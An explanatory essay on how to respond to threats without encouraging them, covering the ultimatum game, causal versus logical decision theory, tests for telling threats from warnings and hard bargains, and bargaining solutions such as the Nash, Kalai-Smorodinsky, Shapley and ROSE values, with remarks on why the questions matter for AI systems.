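# How to give in to threats without encouraging them, and what this implies for bargaining with AI

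## Why paying a threatener invites more threats

A threat is a declared intention to do something that harms another party, the target, and that the threatener would do only to change the target's behaviour. How a target should respond is an old question in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a newer one in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The question arises even when there is only one demand. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article in an online reference work, describes two enemies who share a terrible secret. One of them sets up a mechanism that will automatically publish the secret, badly harming both, unless the other pays 10 bitcoins.

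Suppose publication would hurt the target as much as losing 50 bitcoins and the enemy as much as losing 20. Once the mechanism is running, the target does better to pay, losing 10 bitcoins instead of 50. But the enemy had to decide the day before whether to build the mechanism. The enemy gains 10 bitcoins by building it if the target pays and loses the equivalent of 20 if the target refuses, so it is worth building only if the target seems likely to pay. Being willing to pay saves the target 40 bitcoins once the threat is made, but a target who was unwilling to pay would probably not have been threatened and so would have lost nothing.

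Giving in also encourages other extortionists. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion does most harm, treats this as the strongest signalling effect of giving in, and suggests that it may explain why so many people feel strongly that one should not. But the bitcoin case does not depend on a second extortionist. The first one already acts on a guess about what the target will do, so being predictably willing to give in hurts even a target who will never face another threat.

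A target who refuses on principle avoids this trap if the enemy knows about the principle and cares about the 20 bitcoins. If the enemy misjudges the target, or builds the mechanism regardless, the secret comes out and the target loses 50 bitcoins when giving up 10 would have been enough. So we should evaluate policies, meaning rules that fix in advance how an agent responds to each situation. A good policy has to work well both in its effect on what others do and in the case at hand.

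### The ultimatum game

Economists study much the same problem in a simpler setting, the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, here 10 dollars in whole dollars, with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. They play once, and in the usual laboratory version anonymously, so neither has a reputation to protect.

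The standard analysis uses backward induction, which starts from the last decision in a game and works towards the first. The last decision here belongs to the responder. Faced with an offer of 1 dollar, a responder who cares only about money compares 1 dollar with nothing and accepts, and the same goes for every larger offer. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than 1 dollar, and keeps 9. (An offer of nothing would leave the responder indifferent, which is why the usual account stops at 1.)

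The game represents any bargain in which neither side can trade with anyone else. Arbital gives the example of the only used car for sale in a town with only one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value for the two to share. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 leaves the owner a tenth of that value, like a player who offers $1 out of $10 in the game.

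The responder could do better by promising to reject anything below 5 dollars, if the proposer believed the promise. The proposer would then offer exactly 5, since offering less would earn nothing and offering more would waste money. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But if the proposer offers 1 dollar anyway, the responder has to give up that dollar to keep the promise. A proposer who thinks the responder won't do this can safely ignore the promise.

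The economist Reinhard Selten made this objection precise in 1965. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The promise to reject low offers fails this test, because in the subgame that follows an offer of 1 dollar, the responder gains by accepting. A strategy of accepting every offer of 1 dollar or more passes the test.

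People do not play this way. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of how language models play the game, describes the equilibrium in which a rational responder never rejects 1 dollar or more, and cites earlier experiments in which responders often rejected unfair offers. Proposers seem to expect this, since they offer around 40 per cent of the sum in most experiments. The rejections may come from anger or a taste for fairness, and may be irrational, but they seem profitable, since proposers typically offer much more than a tenth.

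### What makes a refusal believable

The advice to take the dollar rests on causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best from now on. To score an act, a CDT agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability it would have if the agent performed the act, then adds up the results, holding fixed everything that the act cannot physically influence. The proposer has already made the offer, and the enemy has already built the mechanism. Nothing the target does now can change either fact, so a CDT agent takes the dollar and pays the 10 bitcoins.

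Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views, including functional and updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An LDT agent evaluates whole policies rather than single acts. It considers how things would go if its procedure produced each policy, including how anyone who predicted the policy would behave. If the proposer offered 1 dollar because they predicted that the responder would accept it, then accepting was part of what led to the offer, and an LDT responder treats that as a reason against accepting.

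CDT and LDT agents act differently in Parfit's Hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift into town in return for a promise of 1,000 dollars on arrival. A CDT agent would see no reason to pay once in town, because it would already have had the lift. The driver can tell this and leaves the agent in the desert. An LDT agent would pay, so the driver gives it the lift. In the blackmail case, a disposition to pay brings on the harm instead of preventing it. The same calculation therefore leads an LDT agent to pay the driver but refuse a blackmailer who can predict its answer.

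Arbital compares this to the position of central banks. A central bank benefits if financial markets believe that it will not rescue reckless institutions. But traders know that when a large bank is about to collapse, the central bank's directors will find a rescue overwhelmingly convenient, and the benefits of sounding firm will already be in the past. Traders may therefore take the risks anyway.

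A CDT agent can still arrange matters so that refusing is the best act when the time comes. One way is to build a reputation. A responder who expects to play many more times, in front of people who will remember, may give up a dollar now to get better offers later. CDT can recommend this because refusing causes the better offers. But reputation no longer gives the responder a reason to refuse when nobody is watching, or when both sides know they are in the last round.

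The other way is commitment, a visible and credible step that binds an agent to a later action. Most of the early literature was about commitment by the threatener. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from March 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply and the threatener chooses whether to accept or punish. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. He listed four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or either appear or actually be irrational.

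A party to a conflict can gain a lot by binding itself. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on deterrence, *National Security Strategy*, work through a crisis in which two states each decide whether to escalate. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if neither does, both get 0. When neither side can commit itself, Slantchev considers the most reasonable outcome to be that each escalates one time in five, for an average payoff of −0.2. If one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and the other sees this, the other gives way and the committed side gets 1. The real-world methods he gives include automatic retaliation, handing the decision to someone more willing to act, and burning the bridges behind one's own army.

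Targets can use the same methods. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the classic work on the subject, the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces the passage. In the bitcoin case, if a law imposed a fine worth 60 bitcoins on anyone who paid a blackmailer, paying would cost the target 70 and refusing would still cost 50. Even a CDT agent would then refuse, and an enemy who knew the law would not bother to build the mechanism. The law protects the target by making one of the target's options worse. Schelling's book also gives the example of a firm that hands its debts to a collecting agency, which puts the firm out of reach of its debtors' pleas and threats.

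An LDT agent, at least in theory, needs neither the law nor the burnt bridges. It refuses because its policy is to refuse, and the refusal is credible to anyone who understands the policy. But the agent's sound decision theory does not deter a threatener who cannot predict its response, or does not try to. The theory is also unfinished. According to Arbital, nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if an algorithm had produced a different output, and nobody has proved a unique solution to the ultimatum game between two LDT agents.

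Credibility also doesn't determine how much a responder should insist on. If a CDT proposer knows for certain that it faces an LDT responder, the responder can predictably reject everything below 9 dollars, and the proposer will offer 9. A responder that can hold out for half can also hold out for nearly everything, so deciding how much to insist on requires a separate idea of a fair split.

### Three policies

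A target who always gives in never suffers the threatened harm but faces every threat that somebody finds worth making. Similarly, a responder in the ultimatum game who accepts every offer gets 1 dollar.

A threatener who can predict that a target will never give in gains nothing by threatening it. But threats also arise from error, stubbornness or honest disagreement about what is fair, and a target who never gives in bears the full damage of each threat that is carried out. The loss can be far larger than the amount in dispute. In Arbital's example, a responder rejects any offer below what it considers fair, so two agents whose estimates differ by one cent, $5 against $4.99, may both get nothing.

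The remaining policy is to give in at random, just rarely enough that making a threat leaves the threatener worse off on average than not making one. This deters threats, as always refusing does, but spares the target some of the damage when someone threatens anyway.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea came from a bargaining problem that only partly concerned threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, described it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a post that came out of a MIRI workshop. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play a game of four rounds. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent will accept only an arrangement that gives it 14 and the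 other 9. Yudkowsky thought the other should obviously refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because anyone who could read the code of an agent that accepted would never offer it more. He newly suggested that it could still accept a compromise worth, say, 10 to itself and 11 to its opponent. The opponent would then get less than the 12 it could have had by being fair, so it would gain nothing by asking for more. Yudkowsky asked his readers whether the principle was already in the literature, and mentioned that someone had suggested Schelling to him without naming a chapter.

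The 2013 version has no random element, and Yudkowsky remarked that its underlying definition of unexploitability ruled out giving in to blackmail. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a follow-up post, formalised the proposal for games with any number of players, each with its own set of outcomes it considers fair. The random element also came from Yudkowsky, whom Arbital credits with suggesting, in unpublished discussion, that a responder accept low offers with some probability. His online novel *planecrash* brought the idea to a wider audience with a scene in which children learn to divide sweets.

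At least one reader has tried this at work. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes telling his boss before a performance review that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but that the chance would be 90 per cent after an average rating and 50 per cent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die where his boss could not see it, and stayed. He managed risk analysts at a financial company, and one commenter warned that in most other workplaces the announcement would have lost him his colleagues' trust.

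In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024), published as a post and a paper, Mikhail Samin extended the random policy from offers to ultimatums, threats and opponents who commit themselves in advance. A target using this policy could sometimes give in and still leave the threatener worse off for having made the threat.

Much of this later work was written with AI in mind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a MIRI paper, presents the study of decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. Programs also fit the theory better than people do, because one program may be able to inspect another's code and see how it will respond, while a human target has to rely on reputation or on looking convincing. In the discussion under his post, Samin wrote that he mostly meant to make a point about AI systems,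 which he expects to coordinate with one another and rarely race to commit first. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, replied that this problem motivates much of the group's research. The commenter doubted that the policy prevents threats, since a threatener has the same reason to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore the threat, and thought it still very important to work on preventing harmful threats by or against the AIs that people deploy.

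## Telling a threat from a warning or a hard bargain

The policy of giving in only some of the time applies only to threats. If someone shouts that the bridge ahead is rotten, it makes no sense to heed them one time in three. A hard bargain may be annoying, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that successful bargaining, unlike giving in to extortion, does not encourage others to harm you. So a target has to decide whether it faces a threat, a warning or a hard bargain before working out how often to give in.

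The definition of a threat given above has two parts, harm and motive. A warning tells the target about harm that will follow from an action whether or not the speaker hopes to influence anyone. An offer proposes to make the target better off in return for something. Harm is harder to check than motive, because it means being worse off than in some other situation, and people disagree about which situation to compare with.

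### Would they do it anyway?

The main test for a threat is whether the other party would act the same way even if this could not influence anyone. Samin used this test when replying to readers of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, and agreed that someone who acts because the action itself serves them is not making a threat.

A mugger who demands money at gunpoint gains nothing by shooting a victim who cannot be swayed, and he risks a murder charge. He would have no reason to draw the gun if he didn't hope to get money, so this is a threat, whether or not refusing would deter him. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying isn't making a threat in this sense, because he would evict even a tenant he had no hope of persuading, in order to let the flat to someone who will pay. The tenant should treat eviction as a fixed consequence of not paying, and pay the rent.

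One reader suggested that even an agent that resists threats should surely swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards its car, or a charging animal too stupid to guess what the driver will do. Samin replied that it would, as long as swerving does not cause anyone to send more boulders. If someone rolled the boulder down the hill because drivers tend to swerve, it is a threat, and the driver should consider how to respond to the person who pushed it, not just to the boulder.

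A company can use its staff in much the same way. Another reader described customer service workers whose main goal is to send the customer away with nothing, without passing the call to a supervisor. The worker has no authority to give a refund and would refuse anyone, so the refusal seems as impersonal as a boulder. But the company chose to withhold that authority, perhaps because customers then give up, so we should apply the test to the company rather than the worker.

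An agent could also alter its own preferences so that it now wants to carry out the harm. If we asked this agent whether it would go ahead with no hope of influencing anyone, it could truthfully say yes. Samin still counts this as a threat if the agent did not want the harm before the change and made the change to get its way. The difficulty is that a target usually meets the agent only after the change and cannot see its history. As the reader who raised the boulder pointed out, this gives agents a reason to make themselves look like part of nature. (Threateners who bind themselves in advance get a section of their own.)

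The test has to cover influence on anyone, not just on the target. A mafia that gains respect by carrying out its threats may hurt a debtor who plainly cannot pay, because other debtors are watching. Criminal punishment raises the same issue. Samin distinguished between jailing people to stop them from committing more crimes, which a state has reason to do even if it deters no one, and punishment that exists only to deter, which he thought would not work on smarter agents. A reader objected that even a smart citizen should take such punishment seriously, because the state gains from making an example of offenders. Samin answered that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. That may be true, but it doesn't help one citizen in a society like ours, so a punishment can be a threat by this test and still be unwise to defy.

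### Threats and warnings

In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller uses game theory to distinguish threats from warnings. A threat is an attempt to change the game the listener is playing, while a warning gives the listener information, sometimes about the game already in progress. In his example, Biggs and Wedge both want the last slice of pizza at a party. Taking it is worth 5 to Biggs and leaving it is worth 0. Wedge says she will punch him if he takes it, which would reduce the value of taking it to −10. If a bystander, Luke, gives Biggs the same information, Luke is only warning him, because Luke does not control whether Wedge punches him.

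Threats and warnings are harder to tell apart when speakers talk about their own future actions. Schiller imagines someone on a rope bridge who sees a friend about to step onto it and shouts that it will break, which is a warning. In a sinister version, the person on the bridge believes he will push the friend off and shouts that instead. Schiller notes that this person still has a decision to make when the friend steps on, which suggests a threat, but that he may also be reporting what he has already decided.

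Under the test of influence, the man is giving a warning if he would push off anyone who crossed, including someone who could not hear him. Pushing them would still be horrible, but staying off the bridge doesn't reward him for anything. If he would push people only to back up his demand that they keep away, he is making a threat. Schiller also asked people informally about a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" and found that opinions were mixed. That isn't surprising, since readers can't tell from the sign whether the owner would shoot trespassers anyway or only to back up the demand.

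Some speakers disguise threats as plans. Suppose a group of friends is choosing between two films and one of them says "I'm going home". He may have remembered that he left the oven on, or he may be trying to get the others to choose his film. Schiller separates the two by asking whether the others could do anything to prevent him from leaving. If they can't, he has only announced a plan. But a friend who wants his film can always falsely claim that he left the oven on.

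### Is refusing a bad offer a threat?

In July 2026 a user of LessWrong, the online forum where people worked out much of this theory, pointed out an apparent conflict between two pieces of advice popular there, which are to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game and never to make threats or give in to them. Suppose the proposer plans to offer 1 dollar and keep 9, simply because she likes money. The responder tells her that if she offers less than 5, neither of them will get anything. The responder would rather have 1 dollar than nothing, so would refuse only to influence her. By the test of motive this is a threat, so under the second piece of advice she should not give in to it.

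The same problem arises in ordinary bargaining. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article, compares the game to a union that can shut down a company. Strikers usually lose their wages, and most strike only to influence their employer. If motive were all that mattered, almost every refusal to make a deal would be a threat. So we also have to ask whether the refusal harms the other side, and what baseline we should measure that harm against.

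Philosophers who study coercion call the situation used for comparison the baseline. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer proposes to make them better off. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick, who distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral one, which is what morality requires. Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that theories since Nozick have mostly focused on how the demand changes the target's situation. The definition of a threat used here considers both that change and the threatener's motive.

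One reply to the July puzzle was that everything depends on finding a privileged default action, which each party takes if nothing special happens. In the ultimatum game, the obvious default is no deal. A responder who refuses an offer leaves the proposer with nothing, just as the default would, but carrying out a threat to burn her car would leave her with less.

But the default can itself be unjust. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with a normal day, the statistical baseline, this is an offer. Nozick thought that the baseline should be the course of events that the recipient prefers, and since the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, the proposal is a threat. Under the test of motive, this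 first proposal is an offer, because the owner would have beaten the slave anyway. But once the owner learns that he can get tasks done by offering to skip beatings, he has a new reason to keep beating the slave, and his next proposal may well be a threat under that test too.

Critics objected to using the recipient's preferences to decide whether a proposal is a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gorr, who also used preferences to set the baseline, accepted an odd consequence. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's habit of watching television, and Smith proposes to change it for a fee, then Smith is coercing Jones. Motive is a more sensible test. Smith is making an offer because he watches television for enjoyment, but he would be making a threat if he had bought the television to get paid for switching it off.

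The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a different objection to Nozick's baseline, made by Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, yet he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is the situation people would be in without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant there would be no goods at any price, so a higher price is still an offer.

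We sometimes have to subtract more than the proposal itself, however. David Zimmerman described someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for work elsewhere. If we subtract only the offer, the worker seems to gain from it. If we also subtract the interference, the worker would have had a better job, so the proposal looks coercive. Even then, the baseline seems too lenient in some cases. Suppose a man in a boat finds a swimmer drowning and demands a fortune for an easy rescue. If he rows away, she is no worse off than if he had never come, so his demand doesn't count as a threat.

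Other people on LessWrong thought that the answer had to involve fairness. On this view, a player makes a threat when he insists on more than his fair share, so if 5 dollars is fair, insisting on 9 is a threat but rejecting less than 5 is not. The man in the boat would also be making a threat. This test works less well when the parties disagree about what is fair. One commenter imagined a player so deep in debt that only 8 dollars could save him, and thought he would be justified in demanding 8. An opponent who considers 5 fair would call that demand a threat. The payoffs alone can't settle the disagreement, because each player's utility scale is arbitrary.

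Someone else suggested that a threat is a consequence that the wider culture regards as illegitimate. "I'll hit you if you don't give me money" is a threat, while "I'll call the police if you break into my house" is not. Many philosophers hold a similar view of coercion. Kiener explains that they want to say an employer coerces a worker if he tells her to sleep with him or be fired, but not if he tells her to do her job or be fired.

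Blackmail is a hard case for this view. Someone might say he will report a criminal to the police unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. Society approves of reporting crimes, but if the blackmailer would otherwise have kept quiet, he is using the report purely as leverage. Some philosophers add that the proposed act must not be unduly connected to the demand. This correctly classes the blackmail as a threat, but it doesn't settle which connections are undue, and a target who wants to know whether giving in will invite more demands still has to consider the blackmailer's motive.

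The bluntest answer was that refusing a bad offer is a threat and that threats can be good. If a proposer would offer 8 dollars under threat and 2 otherwise, the responder does best to threaten, and the proposer should respond with a policy of giving in only rarely. On this view, both pieces of advice are too simple, which removes the contradiction between them. But the answer gives little guidance in another case the same person raised, where a proposer who is used to people accepting 2 dollars learns that this responder will randomly reject anything below 5. That person said that the right play depends on further details and that the theory is unsolved. If the proposer treats a demand for half like a demand for 80%, she will often lose a deal with someone who only wanted an equal share.

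Yudkowsky suggested a more helpful distinction when a reader asked him about a similar case. People will help a negotiation take place, whereas the target of a threat would prefer that the whole interaction did not happen. Suppose a buyer values her life at a billion dollars and would gain a million from buying an artwork. The seller has a 10 per cent chance of refusing the sale, and someone else has a 0.01 per cent chance of shooting her. Each risk costs her 100,000 dollars on average. She still wants to meet the seller, because she expects to profit overall, but she would rather never meet the person with the gun.

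This suggestion fits the July puzzle well. A proposer who has to offer 5 dollars keeps 5 that she could not have had without the responder, so she should be glad that the responder is there. The responder's refusal is meant to influence her, but it only withholds a gain. However, the suggestion has the same weakness as the subtraction baseline, because the drowning swimmer is also glad to see the boat. The swimmer objects to the price, and whether she should pay it depends on what she thinks is fair.

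### A voting bloc that withholds its support

Before the 2024 US presidential election, some Muslims in Michigan backed Donald Trump because they were angry at the Biden administration's support for Israel. They knew Trump supported Israel even more. They hoped that if Kamala Harris lost their votes, the Democrats would work harder for them next time. The blogger Scott Alexander examined their reasoning in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*.

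Alexander thought voting for Trump was a mistake because it rewarded the candidate who had ignored the group completely. Politicians will learn not to listen if voters punish only the ones who might. He considered having each voter roll a die, vote for Harris on 1 to 4 and for Trump on 5 or 6, and promise to vote for Harris with certainty if she changed her policy. Then he worried that this just gave up bargaining power, since it seemed equivalent to the full threat from a much smaller group. He asked Yudkowsky for his view.

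Yudkowsky compared the situation to the ultimatum game, with Harris's policy as the offer. He roughly guessed that a fair offer would be a policy that lost her half as many votes elsewhere as it gained her from the bloc, such as 50,000 lost for 100,000 Muslim votes gained. If she offered less, the bloc could vote for her with a lower probability. To show that its members do turn out, it could also pair each vote for Trump with one for Harris, so that they cancelled out. Unpaired votes for Trump looked to him like a threat, because they would hurt both the voters and Harris and would make sense only if she might respond. He admitted that the concept was not theoretically solid.

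A reader of the post questioned whether abstaining was really so different from voting for Trump. If these voters preferred Harris, they would have voted for her without any coordination, so staying at home would also hurt her for the sake of influence. The disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Compared with an election in which the bloc votes for Harris as usual, each abstention reduces her lead by one vote and each switch to Trump reduces it by two. Compared with an election without the bloc, an abstention leaves her lead unchanged and a switch reduces it by one. A vote for Trump harms her on either baseline, but an abstention harms her only if she was entitled to count on the vote.

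The voters' motives presumably differed too. A voter who could not bear to support Harris after the war in Gaza would have stayed at home even if no politician noticed, and so was not threatening anyone. Harris would have found it hard to tell this voter from one who stayed at home as a tactic.

Alexander concluded that the bloc should organise and make its size known but avoid the explicit threat. If a party rewards one group for conspicuously deserting it, all the others will soon desert it too. He pointed out that teachers' unions always vote Democrat, yet the party works hard to please them. One example is suggestive, but it can't show that loyal groups in general get what they would have got by threatening. Yudkowsky himself noted that threats can work against an opponent who is bad at decision theory.

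### Sorting a case

No single test handles all these examples, but most of them become clearer if the target takes the questions in this order:

1. Who chose this? Look behind employees, machines and altered preferences for whoever set them up with the target's response in mind.
2. Would that party do it even if it could not change anyone's behaviour? If so, treat it as a warning or a natural hazard and act on the facts.
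3. If not, would it leave the target worse off than if that party had never been involved at all? If it would only withhold a gain, it is a hard bargain, and the target should compare the terms with its idea of a fair split.
4. If it would leave the target worse off, treat it as a threat and apply the policy.

The target often won't know the answers, but it can sometimes find out, for example by checking whether the landlord has other tenants waiting. Otherwise, it should consider every case that would look the same to it and ask whether giving in to all of them would produce more. Samin's answer about boulders follows this principle, since drivers who swerve around fallen rocks on a mountain road don't cause more rocks to fall. But people who pay whenever an official-looking letter demands money will get more such letters, even if some are genuine.

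The target should also weigh the risk of a mistake. If the danger would be severe and is hard to fake, the target should usually act as though the message is a warning. If anyone could easily fake the message, the target should insist on evidence first. In bargaining, the target often doesn't have to decide whether it faces a threat or a hard bargain, since accepting a slightly unfair offer slightly less often does little harm to an honest partner.

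## Settling what a fair split is

A target that gives in less often to worse demands needs a standard for what counts as worse. When Yudkowsky described the early version of the policy in 2013, he assumed that some method existed for finding a fair division. Game theorists have proposed several methods, which can give very different answers.

Suppose a foundation offers two charities, A and B, a grant of $10,000 on condition that they agree how to share it. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. Neither charity can pay the other out of its own funds. Every method discussed here would give each charity $5,000. In one variant of this case, the foundation refuses to let A have more than $6,000. In another, A can bind itself to sue B if the talks fail, which would cost A $1,000 and B $4,000. The table shows how much A would get, in thousands of dollars. B gets the rest.

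| Method | Plain grant | A limited to 6 | A can threaten to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nash solution | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 5 | 3.75 | 5.6 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| ROSE value | 5 | 3 | 5 |

### Splitting the gain

Equal division assumes only that the parties have something countable to divide and equal claims to it. It fails when one party can do better elsewhere. If A and B are dividing 10 and B could get 6 from another funder, B would turn down 5. The obvious fix is to give each party what it would have had without a deal, called the disagreement outcome, and split the rest equally. B then gets 6 plus half of the remaining 4, which makes 8, and A gets 2. Most methods start from the disagreement outcome.

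Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(a − dA) × (b − dB)

Here a and b are the values of the deal to A and B, and dA and dB are the values to them of having no deal. With the plain grant, dA and dB are both 0, and 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4 or 7 × 3. Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also let them agree on lotteries, so they could toss a coin for something they couldn't divide.

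Nash arrived at the product by listing conditions that a solution should meet and proving that only this rule meets them all. The parties should never settle for a deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. The outcome should not depend on the units we use to measure each party's preferences, or change if we remove deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

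Critics mostly object to the last condition. Under it, limiting A to 6 has no effect, since the charities would have chosen 5 each and still can. But before the limit, A could have demanded all 10 and then offered to drop that demand in return for a concession. Losing that option should presumably weaken A's position. Nash defended the condition by arguing that if two people would pick a certain deal as fair from a wide range, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other deals.

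The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, named after two economists, drops this condition. It starts from the most that each party could get without making the other prefer to walk away, written mA and mB, and gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(a − dA) / (mA − dA) = (b − dB) / (mB − dB)

When the foundation limits A to 6 and B can gain at most 10, A gets 3.75 and B gets 6.25, each 62.5 per cent of its maximum. Under this rule, better options for one party never leave that party worse off. Both this condition and the one it replaces seem reasonable, and the charities can't decide by logic alone which to give up.

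The Shapley value also works for larger groups. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time, each taking whatever its arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it takes over every possible order of arrival:

A's share = average of [value of the group with A − value of the group before A joined]

With the plain grant, whoever comes first adds nothing and whoever comes second adds 10, so each charity averages 5. *Ultimatum Game* suggests the same calculation as a reason to regard 5 dollars out of 10 as fair. The method assumes that the parties can share the proceeds freely in something like money. It also shares a weakness with equal division, which is that the result depends on who counts as a party. If B splits into two organisations and the foundation requires all three signatures, each gets 3.33, so the two halves of B get 6.67 in total.

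### Comparing gains measured on different scales

A utility is a number that records how much a party wants an outcome, and its scale is arbitrary. Doubling all of B's utilities wouldn't change any of B's choices. So we can't compare how much utility A and B get from a thousand dollars without a common scale, and we can't work out that scale from their behaviour. Suppose the charities tried to share the grant so that both got equal utility. If A reported 1 point per thousand dollars and B reported 2, A would get about $6,670 and B about $3,330. B could swap these amounts by reporting half a point instead.

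Nash's rule avoids the problem, because doubling B's utilities doubles the product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. In his own example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better, since each man's points are in his own units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also avoids the problem, by comparing what fraction of its largest possible gain each party gets. Equal division and the Shapley value are usually applied to money, which works if an extra dollar is worth about the same to a party however many it already has. Nash showed that his solution gives both parties the same profit in that case.

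But methods that avoid comparing utilities can't take account of need. Suppose B is so poor that the first few dollars matter far more to it than the last few, and its utility is the square root of the money it gets. Nash's solution then gives A 6.67 and B only 3.33, because B has more to fear from ending up with nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also favours A, with 6.18. Anyone who thinks the needier charity should get more has to make that judgement separately.

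The parties may also lie about what they want. B would do better if it could convince A that B valued every dollar equally. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both use up all the available gains and give the parties no incentive to misreport their utilities. Dividing something visible, such as money or hours, at least gives them less to lie about.

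### How a threat gets into the answer

Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. The lawsuit breaks this assumption. If A will sue when the talks fail, the disagreement outcome is (−1, −4), so we maximise (a + 1) × (b + 4). The product is largest when both factors are 7.5, which gives A 6.5 and B 3.5. A gains 1.5 from being able to sue, even though no lawsuit takes place.

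The Shapley value gives the same result if we count what each charity has after failed talks as what it can produce alone. For this grant, both methods reduce to a simple formula:

a = (10 + dA − dB) / 2

Each extra dollar of harm to B raises A's share by 50 cents, and each dollar that the threat would cost A lowers it by 50 cents. A therefore profits from any threat that would hurt B more than it would hurt A. If B adopts 3.5 as its fair share, the threat has already lowered what B considers fair. B will then accept 3.5 every time, and its policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands will never apply.

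Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to situations like this one. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail and binds itself to that choice. They then bargain from the disagreement outcome that their two choices produce. When both value money at a constant rate, A chooses its threat to make dA − dB as large as possible, while B tries to make it as small as possible. This contest has a unique value, which determines the final split.

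Suppose B could countersue at a cost of 2 to itself and 3 to A. If both bind themselves to sue, the disagreement outcome is (−4, −6) and A gets 6. B has recovered $500 by preparing a lawsuit that will never happen. Nash considered only how much the parties like or dislike the possible results, so the merits of the suits make no difference. The later paper *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends the approach to many players by letting every group choose a joint threat, and its settlement is closely related to the Shapley value.

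This may well predict what hard bargainers will do, but a target who defends it as the standard for a fair split encourages the behaviour they want to deter. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, makes this objection to a similar method. If a player acquires an option that they don't care about but that their opponent would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the method lets them demand 500 dollars for not using it, so everyone has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting other people.

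Diffractor's first remedy was to use a disagreement outcome in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. A would lose money by suing, so it would not sue if the talks failed, and the split returns to 5 thousand each. However, some games have many such outcomes, and the parties would have to agree on one. A tiny change in payoffs can also change the split a lot. A would get 5 thousand from the grant if suing would cost it 10 dollars, but could demand about 7 thousand if suing would earn it 10 dollars, because it would then sue if the talks failed. A commenter objected that parties would also have a reason to change their preferences before the talks began, for example by hiring a director who enjoys lawsuits.

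### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), is meant to resist threats without these jumps. It gives each party the average of what it would get if one party, chosen at random, committed itself first and took as much as it could while leaving the other just willing to go along. When the foundation limits A to 6, A would take 6 and leave 4 for B if A went first, while B would take all 10 if B did. The averages are 3 for A and 7 for B.

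If the deals trade off at a varying rate, both parties can do better than this average. The general rule for bargaining is to find an efficient deal at which both have conceded the same amount from the most they could get:

wA × (mA − a) = wB × (mB − b)

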